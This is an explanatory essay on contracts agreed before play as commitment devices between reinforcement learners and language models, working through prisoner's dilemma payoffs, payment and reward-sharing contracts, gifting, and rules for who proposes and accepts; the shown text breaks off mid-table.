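# Contracts agreed before play as commitment devices between learning agents

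## Why agents need commitments, and what a contract adds

An ex-ante contract is an agreement, made before a game starts, about what the players will do or pay one another while they play. A game, in the economist's sense, is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Economists and lawyers study such agreements among people and firms, and computer scientists study them among learning agents, which are programs that choose their own actions and pursue their own goals. Two such agents may fail to cooperate even when both would gain from it, because neither can rely on the other to do its part. A contract can work as a commitment by removing one of an agent's later choices or attaching a penalty to it, so that others can rely on what the agent will do.

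The underlying game consists of the players, moves, rules and payoffs that exist before anyone signs a contract. A contract leaves this game unchanged. The enlarged game is the underlying game plus an earlier stage in which players offer contracts and accept or refuse them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard example, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a study of contracts between reinforcement learners. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The payoffs are negative because they traditionally represent prison sentences.

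| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is better by one point either way, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that gives a player more than any alternative whatever the other players do. B's position is the same, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

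A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from −2 to −3, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone rises from −1 to 0. Welfare, the sum of all payoffs, is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −4 when both do. Mutual cooperation maximises welfare, so economists call it efficient. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by not cooperating though all would be better off if all cooperated. Each defection in the table raises the defector's payoff by one and lowers the other player's by two, which matters for contracts.

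Sometimes only one player is tempted to cheat. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, includes a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each player 10. If the second player keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. Whatever the investor does, the second player does better by keeping the returns, so a sensible investor holds back and both end with 4. An agreement that bound only the second player would be enough to make investing worthwhile.

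### Promises over time

Much cooperation happens in turns, where one side helps now and the other returns the favour later. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), course notes from Pomona College, retells David Hume's example of two farmers. One has crops to bring in today, the other tomorrow, and each harvest takes two people. Two people rowing a boat can each stop as soon as the other does, but the farmer who helps today has no such protection. By tomorrow the neighbour's crops are safely in, and the neighbour gains nothing by helping in return.

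The same thing happens if A moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and B sees the move. If A cooperates, B gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so B defects. A can foresee this, so A defects as well and both get −2. B may promise beforehand to cooperate if A does, but the promise does not change B's payoffs, so B would still defect. The freedom to defect leaves B worse off, because if B were unable to defect after A cooperated, A would cooperate and B would get −1 instead of −2.

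Reasoning backwards from the last move leads to a stricter notion of equilibrium. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is an equilibrium from every point of the game onward, which rules out empty threats and promises. Christoffersen and colleagues use a game called Cleanup to show why the ordinary Nash equilibrium is too loose for contracts. Agents in Cleanup eat apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Suppose one agent would refuse to clean even under a contract that made cleaning worth its while, and another expects the refusal and so never offers the contract. Neither gains by changing its own plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But subgame perfection rules out the refusal as an empty threat, because the first agent would prefer to clean if the contract were in force.

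Economists call one version of the farmers' trouble the hold-up problem, in which whoever pays first is vulnerable to how the other party behaves after being paid. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of a client who pays a builder for a house that will take over a year to finish. They expect the problem to be worse for AI agents than for people, because anyone can start or terminate an agent at will, and it may never build the stable reputation that keeps a builder honest.

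One remedy, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), needs no contract. Suppose two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they split the sum into many small contributions, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one instalment. This works when the task can be divided, but it does little for parties who meet once, over something that one of them must hand over whole.

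### Binding oneself, and bargaining

B's gain from having fewer options illustrates Schelling's best-known idea. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that a player can improve its outcome by limiting its own later choices, provided the others can see that it has done so. His clearest example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 would not convince the seller. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

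In that story the buyer gains at the seller's expense. A promise uses the same power to benefit both sides. Schelling pointed out that one of the privileges of corporations is the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because its promises would not bind it. One matrix in the book is the prisoner's dilemma above with two points added to every payoff. Schelling observed that if the players move at the same time, only a pair of promises helps, and if they move in turn, the player who moves second must be able to promise.

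He held that a promise requires someone with the authority to punish or coerce, and someone who can tell whether punishment is due. In contract theory, a promise needs enforcement, meaning whatever makes its terms take effect, and its subject must be verifiable, meaning that the enforcer can establish what happened. The house-buyer already illustrates a warning in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use", because it serves extortion as well as cooperation.

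In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase asked what happens when one party's business harms another's. He imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land, where adding a third steer to the herd destroys a further $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping the steer. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more. As long as bargaining and enforcement cost nothing, the law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

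Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a harm of this kind. The defector gains one point and the other player loses two, so both can benefit from a bargain in which they pay each other not to defect, or pay for the damage when they do. By Coase's reasoning, self-interested players would make this bargain if they could agree on it and enforce it for free, and doing so would eliminate the inefficiency.

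Coase pointed out that bargaining has costs: the parties must find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract, and inspect to make sure that everyone observes its terms. When these costs exceed the gains from the bargain, it does not happen. Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, expect language models to make agreements much cheaper to form. Even then, the parties would still have to inspect for compliance.

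### Three ways an agreement can work

The word "contract" covers arrangements that act on the players quite differently.

A payment contract moves payoff between players depending on what they do. In the version that Christoffersen and colleagues study, the transfers add up to zero, and every player has to accept the contract before it takes effect. A player who has signed can still defect but cannot break the contract, because the transfer happens automatically. If the transfer is large enough, cooperating becomes the dominant action. It is essential that the players agree to the transfers before play. Reinforcement-learning researchers have also tried "gifting", in which agents may hand over some of their reward as they play, but Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that this cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

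An action contract fixes or restricts what a player will do. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma might agree to let a program make their moves and set it to cooperate for both. The payoffs don't change, so each player would still gain by defecting, but neither can. Schelling counted a manoeuvre as a commitment whether it leaves a player no other option or only lowers the player's payoff if it breaks its word.

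Some agreements are only words. In the formal model of Sajja and colleagues, a contract written in ordinary language is essentially a signal that both players have seen and may take into account when they act. Game theorists call such communication cheap talk when it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk leaves the payoffs unchanged, so defection remains dominant whatever the players have promised. An agreement can have more effect if it is backed by repeated dealings, reputation or enforcement by a third party, all of which Sajja and colleagues name. Without any of these, keeping the agreement may benefit the pair but hurt the player who keeps it. Such an agreement allows breach, which means failing to do what the contract requires despite being able to do it.

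With language models, it is easy to mistake a description of a commitment for an actual one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, includes one prompt where the model reads that the other party has privately stated its intentions, and another where it reads that the other party has signed a binding legal agreement with significant penalties. The model receives both as text, and the agreement is a commitment only if something outside the conversation would impose the penalties.

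Some contracts both fix actions and change payoffs. Wyse and colleagues have language models play a board game in which each step uses up a coloured chip. One of their contracts lists the squares for which each player will supply the other's chip. When a player steps on a listed square, a program takes the chip from the partner, which fixes an action. If the partner has no chip left to give, its score falls to zero, which changes a payoff.

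### Learning agents, and why they may miss the equilibrium

This research uses two kinds of learning agent. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favour actions that have brought it more reward. A language model is already trained before the game starts. It receives a description of the game and an instruction, such as to maximise its own points, then picks a move, often after writing out its reasoning.

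Reinforcement learners usually play Markov games. A Markov game runs over many steps. At each step, the current state and all players' actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each player tries to maximize the expected total of its own rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

Equilibrium theory identifies which combinations of strategies are stable, but it doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach one. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports simulations of Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Two such agents played a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which defection was always dominant. They settled on defection only at low values of the parameter that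 varied between games. At other values they often cooperated, though imperfectly, switching back and forth. They had no memory of earlier moves, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the cooperation. Part of the difficulty in reaching a stable combination arises whenever agents learn together, because what an agent learns about an action depends on what the other agent was doing at the time. Tewolde and colleagues, however, read the wider literature as showing that independent learners in one-shot dilemmas tend towards defection.

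Language models depart from equilibrium for other reasons. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points. In one-shot dilemmas with no contract or other aid, five of them almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In some of its written reasoning, it correctly identified the dominant action but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

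The names of the moves can matter more than the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that reworded the prisoner's dilemma for four models without changing its structure. When the moves were labelled Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time, even after the experimenters rescaled the payoffs. When the labels were Circle and Square, all four models mixed the two moves erratically. These results seem inconsistent with the near-universal defection in *CoopEval*. The studies' different models and prompts may fully explain the discrepancy, but I would not generalize either cooperation rate to language models as a whole.

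Language models also struggle with larger games. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), their success rate at finding the equilibrium was 7% on games with twelve actions per player and 83% on three-action games padded with extra text to the same length. The length of the prompt alone therefore does not account for the failure.

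Experiments on contracts need to observe the same agents playing without one, because they might cooperate anyway. A model that cooperates because a move is named "Cooperate" would have done so without a contract, and two Q-learners can also learn to cooperate without one. A contract may also make cooperation the dominant strategy in theory and still fail with an agent that randomises its moves to stay unpredictable.

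## How payments tied to actions change incentives

Christoffersen and colleagues define a payment contract in a Markov game as a function θ. For any state s and any combination a of the players' moves, it assigns each player i a payment θᵢ(s, a), which is positive if the player receives money and negative if the player pays. At every step the payments have to cancel out:

θ₁(s, a) + θ₂(s, a) + … + θₙ(s, a) = 0

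The contract changes player i's reward for a step from rᵢ(s, a) to rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where θᵢ(s, a) is the payment to the player under the contract. The journal version of this work is *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024).

The prisoner's dilemma has a single state, so payments in it depend only on the moves. Hume's example of two farmers shows why the definition also includes the state. Suppose helping with a harvest costs a farmer 1 and is worth 3 to the neighbour. The farmers could agree that the second pays 1.5 if the first helps today and the second does not return the favour tomorrow. This contract requires tomorrow's state to record whether the first farmer helped. If he did, returning the favour costs the second farmer 1 and refusing costs him 1.5, so he helps. The first farmer can foresee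 this, so he gives up 1 today to gain 3 tomorrow. Each ends with 2 instead of the 0 he would have had without the contract.

### What stays fixed and what changes

A payment contract does not restrict the players' moves or change the probabilities with which those moves lead from one state to the next. In Cleanup, apples grow by the same rule whether or not the agents pay one another to clean the river. Because the payments cancel out, the same moves produce the same total reward at each step, with or without a contract. They also produce the same welfare over the whole game if all players discount later rewards at the same rate. A contract therefore cannot make an inefficient sequence of moves efficient. If a player refuses to sign, everyone plays the underlying game for its original payoffs.

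Once all players have signed, the contract changes each player's payoffs. This may change a player's best reply, which is the move that earns it the most given what the others do. An equilibrium consists of best replies, so the equilibria can change too. The players may then have reason to choose an efficient outcome that was already available before the contract.

One objection to the claim that a contract does not alter the game is that game theorists define a one-shot game by its players, their moves and their payoffs, so changing the payoffs creates a different game. This fairly describes what the players face after signing. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) defines the distance between two such games as the largest difference in any player's payoff in any outcome, or as infinite if the players or the moves differ. By this measure,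 a contract that makes a lone defector pay 1.5 shifts the prisoner's dilemma by 1.5, whereas a ban on defecting shifts it infinitely far.

When players can sign a contract before play, the enlarged game still contains the original game, with its payoffs unchanged, as the branch where somebody refuses. As long as the contract needs everyone's consent, any player can reach that branch by refusing, so it has no reason to sign a contract that it expects to leave it worse off. Agents don't have this option when a designer changes their rewards from outside.

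Tewolde and colleagues point out that in their benchmark, it is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to refuse the contract and then defect. If B is going to refuse, A's signature makes no difference, so A loses nothing by refusing as well. The phrase "without altering the game" is therefore accurate about the moves, the transitions and the option of playing on the original terms, but wrong about the incentives of players who have signed, which a contract must change to achieve anything.

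### How large the payment must be

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the definition with the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section and a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, their payments cancel. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is now half a point better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. When both cooperate, neither agent pays the other.

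To find the smallest payment that works, let each player get R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If a defector pays the other player an amount p, a lone defector gets T − p and its partner gets S + p, while R and P stay as they were. Cooperation is then the better reply to cooperation if R > T − p, and the better reply to defection if S + p > P. Rearranging these gives the two conditions for cooperation to be dominant:

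p > T − R and p > P − S

The first difference is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the second is what it gains by defecting on a defector. In the example both are 1, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Geffner and colleagues use the same dilemma with one point added to every payoff, and have each player promise to pay 1 if the other cooperates. They note that this makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. But each player then gets the same payoff from either move, whatever the other does, so all four outcomes are equilibria, including mutual defection. A slightly larger payment would make cooperation the better move for each player.

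Their contract rewards cooperation and the one in the table penalises defection, but they produce identical payoffs when both players sign. Either way, a lone cooperator collects p from the defector, and the net payment is zero when both players cooperate or both defect.

At p = 2, each player gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, no matter what the other does. Before the payment, a defection lowers the other player's payoff by 2, so the defector pays for exactly the damage it causes, like Coase's cattle-raiser when the law makes him liable for the crops his cattle damage. Above 2, cooperation is still dominant, but a cooperator gets more when its partner defects and pays than when its partner cooperates. Each player would therefore profit from a false finding against the other, so a very large payment is a safe way to deter defection only if the players can trust the record of who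 defected.

### Payments that meet only one of the conditions

The two differences need not be equal. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Defecting on a cooperator gains 1, but defecting on a defector gains 2. If a defector pays 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

A player does better by cooperating if the other cooperates (3 versus 2.5) and by defecting if the other defects (2 versus 1.5), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The contract has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which the better outcome is stable but each player will pursue it only if sufficiently confident that the other will too. Here, cooperating is the better choice if the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Two agents that both start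 out defecting would have no reason to stop, even though they have signed the contract. A payment above 2 would make cooperation dominant, so neither player would need confidence in the other.

When the temptation to exploit a cooperator is the larger of the two, the problem changes. Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with the payment still at 1.5. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 3.5, which beats 3, but cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, which beats 1. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of the other, a game known as Chicken. If neither player randomises, there are two stable outcomes, and in each one player cooperates while the other defects and pays. Total welfare is then 5, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. A payment above 2 would again solve the problem.

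The same reasoning applies to games with more moves, such as the traveler's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues include. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. When both charge $5, a seller who drops to $4 earns $6 instead of $5, and repeated undercutting brings both prices down to $2. Now suppose the cheaper seller must pay the other x dollars. If x is between 1 and 2, neither seller gains by undercutting from $5, but both charging $2 is still an equilibrium. If x is more than 2, charging $5 is at least as good as any other price, whatever the other seller charges, and sometimes better.

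### Unequal players, and more than two

A contract can require different payments from each player. In the trust game described earlier, the second player gets 20 by keeping the returns on an investment and 10 by sharing them. A contract could require the second player to pay the first player 11 if the first invests and the second keeps the returns. Keeping them would then leave the second player with 9, so it shares. Investing becomes dominant for the first player, who gets 10 if the second shares and 11 if it does not, compared with 6 or 4 from holding back. The first player never has to pay under this contract, and the second player's payment depends on both players' moves, which the formal definition allows.

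With three or more players, a contract also has to specify who receives the money. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player can keep one unit or put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the contributor, so a player gains 0.5 by keeping it, whatever the others do. Suppose anyone who keeps the unit must pay 0.6, split equally between the other two. A lone free-rider then gets 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would get by contributing. The payments a player receives from other free-riders do not depend on its own choice, so contributing is the dominant strategy.

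### Payoffs that the original game never offered

In the examples so far, nobody pays anything if the contract works. Geffner and colleagues point to an earlier result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, called k-implementation, that uses the same effect. An outside party changes the players' behaviour without spending its own money, by promising payments only for outcomes that will not happen. In other games, though, the players can gain only if someone actually pays.

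In a small example from Tewolde and colleagues, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Under the contract, player 2 pays 5 if player 1 chooses the top row. Each cell lists the original payoffs and then the payoffs under the contract, with player 1's payoff first in each pair.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 10 → 5, 5 | 0, 0 → 5, −5 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 → 1, 0 | 1, 0 → 1, 0 |

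In the original game, player 1 gets 0 from the top row and 1 from the bottom row, so it chooses the bottom and player 2 gets nothing. Under the contract, player 1 gets 5 from the top row whatever player 2 does, so it chooses the top. Player 2 then chooses Left, because 5 is better than −5, and both players end up better off than in the original game.

No cell of the original game gave player 1 more than 1. Repeating the game could not raise player 1's average payoff above 1 either, since an average of zeros and ones cannot exceed one, and neither could a mediator who chose the players' moves. Tewolde and colleagues regard the ability to exceed this limit as a distinctive power of contracts among the mechanisms they compare. The top-left cell was already worth 10 in total in the original game, but all 10 went to player 2, and player 1 had to give up a point to make that outcome possible.

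Any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both players better off. The exact amount within that range depends on who proposes the payment and who accepts it.

### Why gifts during play do not have the same effect

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved that gifting does not change the equilibria of a one-shot game. In their version, each player chooses a move and a gift at the same time. The giver loses the amount of the gift, and the other players split it equally.

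When players can add gifts to their moves, what a player receives from others does not depend on what it gives. A player who gives something would therefore do better by making the same move and giving nothing, whatever the others do. Every positive gift is strictly dominated, so no player gives one in equilibrium. The game with gifts has the same equilibria as the original game, with a gift of zero added to every move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is still mutual defection.

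Wang and colleagues state the result for equilibria of one-shot games in which players do not randomise. The same argument covers randomised play, because players never choose a strictly dominated move with positive probability in equilibrium. It does not extend to repeated games, where an agent can make its later behaviour depend on whether it received a gift, which can create new equilibria.

Gifts can still affect which of several existing equilibria a pair of learners reaches. Wang and colleagues trained agents on stag hunts in which hunting together earns 2 each, foraging earns 1 and hunting alone brings a loss. They ran each version 1,024 times from random starting points. With a loss of 6, gifts raised the share of runs that ended with both agents hunting from 8.6% to 21.4%. With a loss of 10, they raised it from 0% to 19.0%, but with a loss of 2, they slightly lowered it, from 25.4%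 to 22.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to early gifts making hunting less risky while the agents are still learning. The agents eventually stop giving. This helps in a stag hunt because the game already has a good equilibrium for the agents to reach, which the one-shot prisoner's dilemma lacks.

A contract agreed before play lets a player promise a payment that depends on the other player's move and cannot be withdrawn. Suppose A wants to pay B 1.5 for cooperating. If A chooses the payment at the same time as the players move, it cannot depend on what B does. If A waits to see B's move, it can, but once B has cooperated, A would only lose money by paying, and B can foresee that A will not pay. A contract signed beforehand binds A to pay if B cooperates, so B can count on the payment when choosing a move.

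B also has to know about the promise before moving. Geffner and colleagues mention a model by Sauerberg and Oesterheld in which players commit to transfers at the same time as they choose their moves, so no player can react to another's commitment. Geffner and colleagues report that such seemingly minor differences in timing lead to substantially different equilibria.

### Sharing a fixed part of all rewards

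A contract can also work without listing any moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied agreements in which each player keeps a share s of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. They asked how large s can be while cooperation is still dominant. This maximum share is a measure of the dilemma. The smaller it is, the further the players' private interests are from the group's.

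With two players, each one's payoff after sharing is s times its own reward plus (1 − s) times the other's. Willis and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who cooperates with a cooperator still gets 3. One who defects gets 4s, because the partner has nothing to share, so cooperating is better when s is below 3/4. Against a defector, a cooperator earns nothing itself but receives 4(1 − s), which is more than the 1 from mutual defection under the same condition. At exactly 3/4, the players are indifferent.

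This is the earlier threshold in another form. When one player defects, the rewards are 4 and 0, so if each player gives the other a quarter of their reward, the defector pays the cooperator 1. A payment of 1 makes the players indifferent between cooperating and defecting in this game, because T − R and P − S are both 1. In any two-player dilemma of this kind, sharing has the same effect as making a defector pay a cooperator (1 − s)(T − S), where s is the fraction of their own reward each player keeps.

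Contracts that share rewards must give away more of each player's reward as the number of players grows. Willis and colleagues extend their game so that the benefit of 3 from each cooperator is spread evenly over everyone else, while a defector still gains 1. For cooperation to be in each player's interest, a player can then keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward, where n is the number of players. This is 60% with three players, 25% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. A contract that charged slightly more than 1 for each defection, however, would work in a group of any size, because a defector's gain stays at 1.

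Shares have practical advantages, however. Willis and colleagues object that payments tied to actions can be burdensome, because a full contract has to specify a payment for every combination of moves in every state. A sharing agreement needs only one number, set once before play. It also does not require anyone to define defection, which is easy to do in a two-by-two table but may be difficult in a game like Cleanup.

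Players can often keep more if they don't have to share equally with everyone. In another three-player version, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player around a circle. Under equal sharing, each player can keep at most 3/5. If each instead gives everything it shares to the player whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep 3/4, however large the circle is. Willis and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the best set of shares for any dilemma covered by their definition. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of players because it has to check every combination of moves.

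The smallest transfer that removes a dilemma may not be fair. Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's rewards are three times the other's, so that mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. Their method leaves each with 6. The first player could reasonably object to losing its advantage, even though 6 is better than the 3 it would get from mutual defection. They also found that players in Chicken may have no reason to sign a contract. In their version, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can expect 4 from defecting but only 3 under the contract.

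### Where payoff cannot be transferred

All of these contracts assume that players can transfer payoff to one another. According to Willis and colleagues, this requires a common currency that all players value equally and the ability to make binding agreements. The prison sentences in the traditional prisoner's dilemma cannot be transferred, because one prisoner cannot serve part of the other's. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that would be worth less to anyone else because its owner is emotionally attached to it.

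A payment deters defection through the defector's loss, whether or not the other player receives it. Suppose a defector in the prisoner's dilemma above loses 1.5 and the other player gains nothing. Defecting on a cooperator would yield −1.5, compared with −1 for cooperating, and defecting on a defector would yield −3.5, compared with −3 for cooperating, so cooperation is still dominant. Geffner and colleagues let players commit to destroying some of their payoff instead of handing it over. Unlike a transfer, this penalty lowers the players' combined payoff, so two defectors would end up with −3.5 each instead of −2.

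A payment is more likely to fail when it has to persuade someone to make a sacrifice. In the example where player 2 pays 5 for the top row, player 1 gives up 1 by choosing it. If the payment is worth less than 1 to player 1, the contract fails, however much it costs player 2.

In reinforcement-learning experiments, agents are almost guaranteed to be able to make payments and to respond to them, because rewards are numbers that the experimenters compute. They can subtract 1.5 from one agent's reward and add it to another's. An agent that trades on behalf of a company would need something of value to pay with, and the prospect of losing it would have to affect the agent's behavior.

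## How the rules for offers and acceptance decide the outcome

A payment above 1 makes cooperation the dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma, but someone has to offer that contract and someone else has to accept it. Offers and replies are moves in the enlarged game, and players choose them out of self-interest. The same dilemma can end in cooperation always, sometimes or never, depending on who may make offers, what the offers may contain and who may refuse them.

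### One proposer, and a veto for everyone else

Christoffersen and colleagues let one player propose a single contract, which each of the others accepts or refuses. If all accept, the contract applies throughout the game. If anyone refuses, everyone plays the game without a contract. The theorem covers Markov games in which every player can see the full state. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracting is efficient, so the players can't get stuck in a bad one.

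The proof starts with a ceiling on what the proposer can get. Let W be the highest welfare that the underlying game allows, and let dᵢ be what player i gets there after a refusal. Payments between players cancel out, so no contract can raise the total above W. Every other player can refuse and get dᵢ, so none will accept less. If the proposer is player 1, it can never get more than

W − (d₂ + d₃ + … + dₙ)

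The proposer can reach this ceiling with a contract that names an efficient plan, specifying a move for every player in every state, and requires anyone who departs from the plan to pay the others more than the departure could gain. An efficient plan never needs to randomise, so a single move is enough to reveal a departure. With this penalty, following the plan is best for each player whatever the others do, and the total comes to W. The contract also includes a signing payment, which is due whatever the players do afterwards. The proposer sets this payment so that every other player i ends with exactly dᵢ, and keeps the rest. A player who would lose from the efficient plan receives a signing payment instead of making one.

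In the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences, W is −2 and a refusal leaves B with −2, so A's ceiling is −2 − (−2) = 0. A can reach it by proposing that a lone defector pays the other player 1.5, as in the previous section, and that B also pays A 1 for signing:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
| **A defects** | −0.5, −2.5 | −1, −3 |

Each player scores half a point more by cooperating, whatever the other does. A ends with 0 and B ends with −2, the same payoff B would get without a contract.

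In equilibrium, B accepts this contract even though it gains nothing from it. If B refused, A could ask for a signing payment of 0.99 instead. B would accept, because that would leave it with −1.99 rather than −2, and A would get −0.01 instead of the −2 that follows a refusal. By asking for 0.999 or more, A could get as close to 0 as it liked. No equilibrium can therefore give A less than 0, because A would switch to one of these offers. A gets 0 only if both players cooperate and B keeps exactly −2, so B must accept an offer that leaves it indifferent.

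### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that contracts can attach a payment of any size to any move in any state, that players can afford the payments, and that enforcement never fails. The proposer must also know the game well enough to work out the efficient plan and what each player would get after a refusal. In the 2024 journal version, Haupt and colleagues state the theorem under the same two main conditions, full observability and a sufficiently rich set of contracts. They also show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare more generally, even when players see only part of the state.

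With three or more players, voters can reject a contract that would benefit them all. If A proposes a contract and B and C vote at the same time, both refusing is an equilibrium because neither can bring the contract into force alone. The proof does not address this case. It holds if each voter votes as though its own vote will decide the outcome, as it does when there is only one voter.

The argument also treats dᵢ as fixed, although what happens after a refusal could depend on which offer the players refused. For example, a game might have two equilibria, one worth 3 to A and 1 to B and the other worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and an efficient outcome worth 5 in total. Suppose both players expect A's preferred equilibrium if A proposes nothing, and B's if A proposes a contract that B refuses. B will then accept only a contract that gives it at least 3, which leaves A with at most 2. A does better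 by proposing nothing and getting 3, so the players end with a total of 4 instead of 5. This cannot happen if strategies depend only on the current state and the state does not record the refused offer. It also cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

### Who gets the gain

Signing raises welfare in the prisoner's dilemma from −4 to −2, and the proposer, A, gets both points. Tewolde and colleagues count this unequal division as the weakness of contract rules that exclude inefficient equilibria. B does half of the cooperating but ends up no better or worse off than before. B cannot bargain, because its only reply to a bad offer is to refuse. Refusing would hurt A more than B, but A knows that B would gain nothing by it.

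Tossing a coin for the right to propose would give each player −1 on average, although the loser of the toss would still end with −2. Another remedy is to allow fewer contracts. If A could propose only a payment for lone defection, at the same rate for both players, any rate above 1 would lead to −1 each. This smaller set of contracts achieves the same total welfare here and divides the gain equally. It would fail in games where one player has to be compensated for an efficient move, such as the earlier example in which player 2 pays 5 for the top row. The larger set guarantees efficiency in every game, but it also lets the proposer take the whole gain.

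### Two proposers

Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample showing that their theorem no longer holds with two proposers, though that arrangement might seem fairer. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how this can happen. Suppose A and B propose contracts simultaneously, and a contract takes effect only if the two match. A proposes the contract above, which gives A 0 and B −2, and B proposes its mirror image. The proposals don't match, so both players defect and get −2 each. If A copied B's proposal instead, it would still get −2, and the same is true for B. Because each player has claimed the entire gain, neither benefits from backing down alone, and the inefficient outcome is an equilibrium.

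This example shows that the theorem depends on one player setting the final terms. It does not show that all joint proposals fail, because other rules for combining two proposals have other equilibria.

### Promises that need no consent

Players could also make promises to each other instead of agreeing on a common contract. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) analyses this arrangement. All players simultaneously announce what they will pay the others in each outcome of the game. The promises are public and binding, can be of any size, and do not require acceptance. The players then choose their moves. There are no hidden facts or bargaining costs, so by Coase's reasoning the outcome should be efficient.

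The paper's main example is a public good to which two players can each contribute one unit. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3, while contributing costs 5. This gives a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing is never worse than withholding, and mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. The trouble is that these promises are not the best ones to make. Suppose B has promised its 2. Instead of promising the same, A can promise to pay B 1.01 for every unit that either of them contributes. With both promises in force, the payoffs are:

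| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.98, 2.02 | −0.01, 3.01 |
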